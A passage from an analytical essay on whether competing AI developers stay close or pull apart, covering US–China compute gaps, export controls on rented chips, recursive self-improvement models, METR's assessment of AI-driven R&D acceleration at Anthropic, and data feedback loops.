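so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% per step would hardly show on a benchmark, but it lets the agent do jobs twice as long. Real tasks are more forgiving than this, since agents can notice and fix mistakes.

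Whether rival agents converge therefore depends partly on what they are competing over. If a client wants an invoice checked, two agents that both get it right are equally good, even if one had more training compute. In a direct contest, the stronger agent keeps its advantage. A chess engine on any recent phone can beat the world champion, but it still loses to a stronger engine. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of Hex, Connect Four and other games in which Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of training compute. If that pattern holds, a constant ratio of compute between two players gives a constant Elo lead, and a growing ratio gives a growing lead, at least until both approach perfect play. Contests in which the best bidder takes the whole prize are more extreme, because the leader can keep winning by a margin too small to matter elsewhere.

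### Getting more from the same compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, through better model designs, data and training methods. Estimates of the pace vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, in which the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Other estimates put the factor at about 6, or at 16 to 60. A training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 360 next year on the lowest of these figures and 17 on the highest.

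Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate holds fixed. The lowest figure holds loss fixed, so it measures how much less compute is needed to predict text equally well. Higher figures tend to hold benchmark scores fixed, so they include improvements made after the initial training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. They can also include gains from tuning to the benchmark and training on a stronger model's outputs. A rate of 60 is therefore probably closer to how fast the compute needed to match a leader's old results falls than to how fast the leader gets more capability from its own compute.

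Better algorithms let a follower reach last year's frontier sooner, but they don't narrow the gap by themselves, because leaders also use them to advance the frontier. If a better algorithm triples everyone's effective compute, a developer with 16 times as many chips as a rival still has 16 times as much effective compute.

Some improvements even favour the leader. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, because it raises the exponent in the scaling law and so helps large training runs more than small ones. Raising the exponent by 10%, for instance, would make a 16-fold advantage in compute worth as much as a 21-fold one was before. Leaders can also keep methods secret, which slows the follower's growth without stopping it. Fogelson and colleagues note that meek metrics still converge eventually in both cases, as long as some progress is shared,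 though this could take a long time if most of it is secret.

### Turning a compute advantage into months

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, gives the United States about 16 times China's AI computing power and puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind. How far behind should they be on compute alone? If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year for both, then the follower's expected lag in months is 12 × ln(R) / ln(g). Gundlach and colleagues give growth of 5x a year for the compute in the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022. The rest of this table is arithmetic, with a 7-fold advantage added for comparison:

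| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with a 16-fold advantage | Lag with a 7-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 15 months |
| 3x | 12 months | 9 months |
| 6x | 10 months | 7 months |
| 16x | 8 months | 5 months |
| 60x | 6 months | 4 months |

Given their rivals' 16-fold advantage in compute and efficiency gains of 3x, Chinese models should be about a year behind. The observed lag is about half that, so something besides compute must be helping them.

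The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes a similar calculation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index and got a lag of about 13 months, which implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. According to 80,000 Hours, IFP estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These numbers are consistent, since two fourfold increases would bring a follower from a sixteenth of the leader's compute to all of it. But if the 13-month figure is too high, it leaves too much for distillation to explain, and anything else that helps followers would contribute to the same shortfall.

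The six-month lag in the bottom row of the table may still depend on what followers learn from leaders. The row uses only compute and efficiency, but the 60x figure would hide that dependence if it already includes such learning.

The 16-fold figure is also uncertain, because sources differ on what it measures. 80,000 Hours treats it as the ratio between the two countries' total AI computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the IFP study, applies it only to compute for training, as Heffernan does. The narrower reading is more plausible. ServerNews gives China's total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. Sixteen times that would be about 74 million, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's total at around 20 million.

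On either reading, the figure is a national total spread over many companies, and no single training run uses all of it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute in one project is what counts. It estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. These figures date from around 2025, but they show how far a company's position can differ from its country's. A government could narrow the gap between the leading projects by merging its companies' existing chips into one project.

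### Who holds the compute

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But a developer that is short of chips can sometimes rent them from a rival. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX, which develops its own models, now rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

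The United States is receiving a growing share of new AI computing power, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. The American share was 60% to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, the United States received about 72% and China under 10%. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

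Counting chips by location misses those that Chinese companies use abroad. According to ServerNews, IFP estimates that about 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents are rented from foreign data centres, and expects this to rise to 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total, about an eighth of the world's compute, most of it from domestic companies and foreign rentals.

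Smuggling adds to China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of its compute at the time. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

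Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even if it raised output from 800,000 chips to four million. Memory is one bottleneck. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

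### Export controls and rented chips

The United States and its allies have tried to keep the compute gap open. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China since 2019, and the United States has since restricted sales of the best chips and the fast memory they need. But in January 2026, Washington approved some sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the best. The Institute for Progress objects that H200s use manufacturing capacity that could make better chips for American customers. It argues that while that capacity is scarce, the United States loses more computing power from each H200 sold to China than China gains.

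These controls covered the sale of chips but left renting largely open. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips moved from China to neighbouring countries, where data centres could rent them out to Chinese customers. 80,000 Hours recounts one case from 2025, in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training a model on about 300 rented servers, and the engineers planned to fly home with the finished model.

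On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls in this way, and it took effect four days later (BIS, 2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). If the servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, together they would have had about three times that many.

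The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if a data centre later starts renting them out in this way. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying American companies. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity.

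By early December there was some evidence that the rule was having an effect, mostly on companies' plans. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers were reconsidering whether to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based company that would use them to provide computing power to the Chinese company ByteDance. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models.

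VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) has the most specific claims. Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was behind schedule, and one source said the rule could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot AI said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas compute. Neither claim is strong evidence yet. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the Z.ai delay, so the model was probably late for other reasons too. Operators who already rent to Chinese companies also have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

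If the rule worked and China lost the roughly one third of its compute that IFP expects it to rent by the end of 2027, the American compute advantage would grow by half. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would add less than two months to China's lag, according to the formula. Moonshot's fears imply a much larger effect, but both could be right. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, so they would lose far more than a third of their compute. Training a flagship model also requires thousands of good chips working together for weeks, and the scattered chips that remained couldn't easily replace them.

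Chinese developers are looking for ways round the rule. Some are exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious link to China, Hindustan Times reports, and DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. A strong V5 would be good evidence that Chinese hardware can support training near the frontier.

Earlier enforcement reduced the flow of hardware to China. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But fewer imports did not necessarily mean weaker models, especially while renting chips remained possible.

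Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers and so has an interest in the matter, argues that action against both distillation and evasion of export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to the table's 12 months for a 16-fold advantage. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a 24-month lead would need a 225-fold advantage. In the longer run, Fogelson and colleagues expect controls to hold a follower back permanently on measures without a ceiling, but only to delay it on measures that have one. Controls might therefore delay the point at which a follower's agents can reliably exploit a known software flaw, but not prevent them from reaching it.

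### Experiments and copies

The training runs that produce finished models use a minority of developers' compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for research and experiments. Developers test ideas on smaller models before they risk a full-size run, and many efficiency gains come from these tests. A company with 16 times the compute can run 16 times as many tests of the same size. It can also run larger tests, which matter if, as Fogelson and colleagues suggest, some methods only help at scale. A follower might never find such a method with the tests it has enough compute to run. Two developers whose latest models were trained with similar amounts of compute could therefore be improving at quite different rates.

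This advantage has limits. Developers presumably try their most promising ideas first, so the sixteenth test is worth less than the first. A discovery also helps followers once they learn of it, and they don't have to pay for the failed experiments.

Running agents also takes compute, and the returns can be much better than in training. If an owner with 16 times the chips gives each copy of its model a separate client or target, its output is 16 times as large. Under the scaling law, using the same 16-fold advantage for training cuts reducible loss by about a third.

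When all the copies work on one problem, the benefit of having more of them depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the attempts are independent, and somebody can recognise a success. A side with 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while a side with 160 has about an 80% chance. With 1,000 attempts against 16,000, both sides are almost certain to succeed, so the larger side gains only speed. Fogelson and colleagues describe the same flattening in real results on repeated attempts. They leave open what happens to economic returns when a richer developer spreads its compute over more tasks, which is closer to what rival agents would do.

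Serving customers and training better models compete for the same chips. According to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and paused new subscriptions while it added more. A follower that releases a popular model may have to choose between turning customers away and delaying its next model. A leader with more chips can put off that choice longer, and revenue from the customers it keeps helps pay for more chips.

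## AI systems that speed up their own development

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed up development further. If this effect is strong, the developer with the best model also improves fastest, and even a small lead can grow without the developer having more chips than its rivals.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the best-known argument about this in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Both expected AI to change the world, but they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else within days or weeks, or whether many would share in the progress. Yudkowsky's research institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), whose title uses "foom" as slang for a sudden leap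 in ability.

Yudkowsky thought that one project could get far ahead of the others. He argued that human brains have so far made all the improvements in technology while staying much the same themselves, but an AI that was good at AI research would improve the intelligence doing the research. It could rewrite its own code, which people can't do with their neurons, and it could move onto more hardware as soon as it got access. He also argued from evolution that a modest change in design can bring a huge gain in ability, since human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the moon.

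He expected an AI that sped up its own development either to stall, because each improvement made the next one much harder, or to improve too fast for people to follow. Steady progress would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, which would be a strange coincidence. If an AI could go from modest to overwhelming abilities in a week, a project with a month's lead over its closest rival would have no competition.

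Hanson agreed that growth could become very fast, and he expected computer emulations of human brains to make the world economy double in weeks or months. But he doubted that the growth would happen in one place, because most innovations are small and most are useful only in combination with many others. A project that cuts itself off from other innovators would therefore lose more than it gains.

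Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps using the tools it makes to make better ones. Many real companies do this to some degree, and none has outgrown the rest of the economy. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse in the 1960s, deliberately tried to do this by having his team use its inventions to invent more. The inventions spread to everyone, and the team never came close to dominating its industry.

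Hanson also thought that a mind's ability comes mostly from a lot of knowledge gathered piece by piece, rather than from a few insights into how minds work. If so, projects that trade knowledge should beat one that works alone. Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs might be unable to use each other's parts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson resumed their debate about self-improving AI in 2017, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky argued that this showed how quickly a simple design could overtake a large body of human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is a single narrow game and that a general mind would need many such tools.

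Yudkowsky and Hanson can both find support in what has happened since. The strongest models use one general design that learns almost everything, which looks closer to what Yudkowsky described than to a slow trade in hand-made parts. But building them took enormous amounts of compute and text, and the leading companies have stayed about two months apart, much as Hanson would have expected. There was little evidence about self-improvement itself until recently, because AI did very little AI research.

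In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the dispute as a question about returns, asking how much more capable an AI becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself.

### A simple growth law

Let A be a developer's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^k

where t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research at all. If k is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed of improvement, which gives ordinary exponential growth at a fixed percentage per month. If k is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising.

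Suppose that two developers follow this law six months apart and that no ideas, models or staff pass between them. With k = 2, one solution gives the leader a capability of 1/(24 − t) and the follower 1/(30 − t), with t in months. With k = 1/2, the leader has ((t + 6)/2)² and the follower (t/2)². The table shows the leader's capability divided by the follower's. For k = 1, it assumes that capability doubles every six months. A different doubling time would change the ratio, but it would still be constant over time.

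| Month | Ratio with k = 1/2 | Ratio with k = 1 | Ratio with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1.78 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.59 | 2 | 7 |

With k = 2, the ratio starts at 1.25 in month 0 and grows without limit as month 24 approaches. With k = 1/2, it starts higher, falls to 1.56 by month 24 and keeps falling towards 1. All these developers benefit from feedback, but the leader's lead grows by this measure only if k is above 1.

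As with time horizons, whether the rival agents diverge or converge depends on the measure. The calendar lag is six months in every column. With k = 1/2, the capability gap triples from 27 to 81 between months 6 and 24, while the capability ratio falls.

The value of k also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles at a steady pace has k = 1, but the same progress is roughly a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means k = 0. So a claim that AI progress is or isn't explosive means little without knowing what A measures.

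### What sets the strength of the feedback

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied this feedback for software alone, with the number of chips held fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), focus on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling in efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

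A standard model of research links r to k. Let software efficiency S improve at the rate

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In this model r = λ/β. When AI does all the research, R grows in step with S, so the equation becomes dS/dt = S^(1 + λ − β). That is the growth law with k = 1 + λ − β, and k is above 1 exactly when r is. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and k is 1.1. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and k is 0.8, and progress slows down in percentage terms even though AI does all the work.

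Full automation is not enough to keep progress accelerating, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, notes that some writers have treated it as enough. The paper distinguishes a feedback loop from a self-sustaining acceleration, two ideas that are often confused. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs become its later inputs, which has long been true of AI. A self-sustaining acceleration is rarer and requires AI systems to be able to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Whether they can depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

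Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, based on past research on computer vision and other software, but the data are limited. In later work for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden consider values from 0.4, at which progress would soon slow down, to 3.6, at which it would accelerate explosively. They estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

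#### Compute for experiments

These estimates could be too high if research depends on experiments as much as on thinking. A thousand AI researchers using the chips that ten people used to share will spend much of their time waiting for results. They can design better experiments, but at some point more thought about the same data stops helping.

Nobody knows how soon that point comes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading developers to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute. They substitute easily in one version of the paper's model, but hardly at all in another, which allows for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. If the second version is right, a better model does little to speed up a developer that doesn't also have more chips, and the race again depends on who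 has the most compute.

#### Work that AI can't do yet

The tasks that AI can't do also limit the feedback. If AI does a share f of research work instantly and people do the rest as before, the whole process runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 80% multiplies it by five, and automating 95% multiplies it by 20. So k need not be constant. A leader might gain little from self-improvement for years and then gain a great deal by automating the last few tasks a few months before its rivals.

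Coding provides a partial test of whether AI systems speed up their own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, every standard economic model implies that AI has more than doubled a researcher's total output.

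If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and all the other work were a strict bottleneck, so that each piece of code needed as much of it as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck, or that much of the extra code is worth little. A commenter on Kwa's note says the second could happen if a team tries many more product ideas in code but finds good ones only about as often as before. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

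### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives direct evidence from inside a leading developer. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people.

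METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

#### The estimate

The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

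METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this share very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

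People still run AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Employees' estimates are higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. If the 12-fold figure were accurate, a company-wide speed-up of only two would mean that a bottleneck, perhaps a shortage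 of compute for experiments, held up most of the extra work.

#### How sure the figure is

The 1.9 figure depends a good deal on METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR also warns that AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

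Part of the acceleration between the two periods may come from the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rather than from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures, compared with a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so METR's baseline includes almost a year without one.

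The growth law's forecast depends heavily on how much doubling times have fallen. If k is constant and above 1, capability's doubling time shrinks by the same amount every month until it reaches zero. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 16 months apart. If doubling times fell by a factor of 1.9 between them, they would reach zero around October 2027 on the same trend. With a factor of 1.1, the lowest of METR's estimates, they would reach zero in about 2039.

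Neither date is a forecast. A single jump to a faster pace, followed by steady growth, would fit the same two averages, in which case k would be 1. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. METR is more cautious. It saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it has little confidence in its current view.

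#### The redactions

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. The public can examine the AECI result more easily than the 80% share or the apparent lack of bottlenecks, but the latter two matter more for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. Seeing the removed evidence might not settle those two claims, because METR reports that much of it has several plausible interpretations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team was partly divided.

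Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. If the second reason is sincere, Anthropic believes that rivals could copy at least some of the methods that speed up its development, as Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky, and is withholding them for now.

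#### What had Anthropic already said?

METR's figure is higher than those Anthropic had published in the system cards that accompany its models.

| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |

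The figures are consistent, because the September card gave only a lower bound, which is also the bottom of METR's interval. Infobae explains that METR got 1.9 instead of the Haiku card's 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. These models matter more than the step from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests, because they make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. With public models alone, as thezvi points out, one could argue that it did.

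Some of what has changed since the summer is how much the public knows, rather than how fast Anthropic is moving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

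This evidence covers a single company, so it can't show whether leaders gain more from self-improvement than followers do. Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for all developers. That may mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Testing for divergence would require the same access to a follower over the same months.

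### When rivals can buy the uplift

Anthropic and its competitors sell their models, so a follower can use a leader's AI to do its own research. The follower then gains some of the leader's speed-up each time the leader releases a new model. The growth law above leaves this out because it makes each developer's speed depend only on its own AI.

The gap between rival developers could depend on when each one benefits from AI that speeds up research. Suppose that time horizons double every four months and that the follower is six months behind, so the leader's horizon is about 2.8 times as long. AI then doubles the pace of research, which cuts the doubling time to two months. If each developer can use only its own models, the follower gets the speed-up six months after the leader. It stays six months behind, but the leader's horizon becomes eight times as long as the follower's. If both get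 the speed-up on the same day, the ratio stays at 2.8 and the lag shrinks to three months.

The situation is probably between these two cases, because developers use new models themselves before they sell them. The Indian Express reports that one of the models in METR's assessment finished training in July, and Anthropic still hadn't released it in November. The employees' polls may not be reliable, but they suggest that a model a few months newer can provide twice the benefit. A follower that can only buy released models would then do research with much weaker help, even if it bought the best one on sale.

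A follower that buys access to a leader's model might also be able to afford less help from AI agents than the leader. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days, and a follower with 200 researchers would pay $120 million a year, much of it to the company it was trying to catch. A leader pays only what it costs to run its own models. The follower also needs chips for the experiments the agents propose, which access to a model doesn't provide.

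Leading AI companies can also refuse to sell their models to rivals. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Such companies can use open-weight models instead, but these speed up development only as much as older frontier models did. Selling to rivals weakens the argument that one leader will pull far ahead, especially between companies that buy freely from one another. It helps the followers furthest behind less, because they have fewer chips and in some cases can't legally buy the best models.

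### Ceilings on software

Even explosive growth in AI capabilities must eventually stop, because a given set of chips can produce only so much ability, however good the software. After the leader reaches this limit, the follower keeps improving until it does too.

If capability in the k = 2 example has a ceiling of 1, the leader reaches it in month 23, when the follower is at 1/7. The follower then goes through its own explosion and reaches the ceiling in month 29.

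| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 23 | 1 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 28 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The leader becomes seven times as capable as the follower, and six months later the two are level again. A higher ceiling makes the peak gap larger but hardly changes how long it takes to close. With the ceiling at 10, the leader would be 61 times as capable at the peak, and the follower would still catch up six months later. So even if software converges in the end, as expected, the gap could be enormous before then. It might do lasting damage if the leader used those months to keep the follower from ever catching up.

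The example also assumes that the follower can reach the ceiling. A developer with too few chips for the largest experiments could get stuck below it. Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to the limits of software as one of the main uncertainties about how large an explosion would be, and that distance can't be measured directly.

Once both developers have the best possible software, they differ only in resources. Their agents could then be equally capable at any task the smaller developer's chips can handle, while the larger developer remains far more powerful.

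Further growth would have to come from hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes feedback loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more factories to make them. These loops should be slower than software ones, since a factory takes years to build. They also involve many suppliers in several countries, so it is harder for one project to keep the gains to itself. Hanson's picture of shared growth fits this stage better than a software explosion inside one company.

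The acceleration that METR measured depends on a company with thousands of employees and vast numbers of chips, unlike the AI Yudkowsky imagined, which rewrites its own code. An agent acting independently has neither the employees nor the chips, so it probably can't speed up its own development much unless it gains control of a developer's compute. Rival agents are therefore unlikely to diverge this way through their own efforts, but they could diverge quickly if one's developer pulls ahead of the other's.

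## Private data, users and lasting specialities

Developers also compete for records of how people use their models. A developer with many customers learns what they ask for, which answers they accept and where the model fails. If these records make the model better, more people pay for it, and the developer can spend the revenue on more compute and data. If this feedback loop is strong enough, the leading developer could widen its lead over rivals.

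### When a lead in data grows

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a company's stock of useful data, D, with this equation:

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Q is how much people use the company's model, η is how much useful training data each unit of use yields, and μ is how fast old data loses its value as people start to ask for different things. If η and μ are the same for two rivals, the leader's share of the data grows only while its share of use is larger than its share of the data. For example, a leader with 60% of the data gains share if it has 65% of the use but loses share if it has 55%, even though its model is still used more than its rival's. If old data loses 10% of its value a month, half the value is gone in about seven months.

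In this model of the market, the outcome depends on how strongly a better AI model attracts users. The market settles with several companies if that attraction is below a certain threshold, but one company takes the whole market if it is above.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) adds prices and a point beyond which more data no longer improves the product. In its model, a product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any learning and f(N) is the value added by what the company has learned from N periods of sales. In the basic version, a company that wins the customers in one period wins them in every later period.

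But a company that starts with less data can still win. Suppose an incumbent's product and an entrant's product are both worth 10 without learning. Data can eventually add 4 to the incumbent's product and 6 to the entrant's, because the entrant has better training methods. The entrant's product will eventually be worth 16 and the incumbent's 14, so the entrant may choose to sell at a loss until it has learned enough.

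How long private data gives a company an advantage also depends on how much data its product needs before it stops improving. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright contrast smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat soon learns what temperature a household likes, so a rival maker needs little data to catch up. A driver-assistance system might reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving, but it needs far more to reach 99.99%, and it isn't safe enough for wide use without that extra accuracy. AI agents that do long tasks are more like the driving systems, because halving their error rate per step doubles the length of task they can finish. Records of rare failures could therefore stay valuable for a long time.

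Diminishing returns to data don't always protect companies that are behind. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulated companies that learn only from the users who choose them, and found that a small advantage in data led to a large difference in market share. Earlier studies of learning without competition had found that a little extra data hardly mattered. With competition, a slightly worse product loses users and the data it needs to improve. The company with the better algorithm can still win if enough users pick a company at random, because those users give it some data to learn from.

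### From users to a better model

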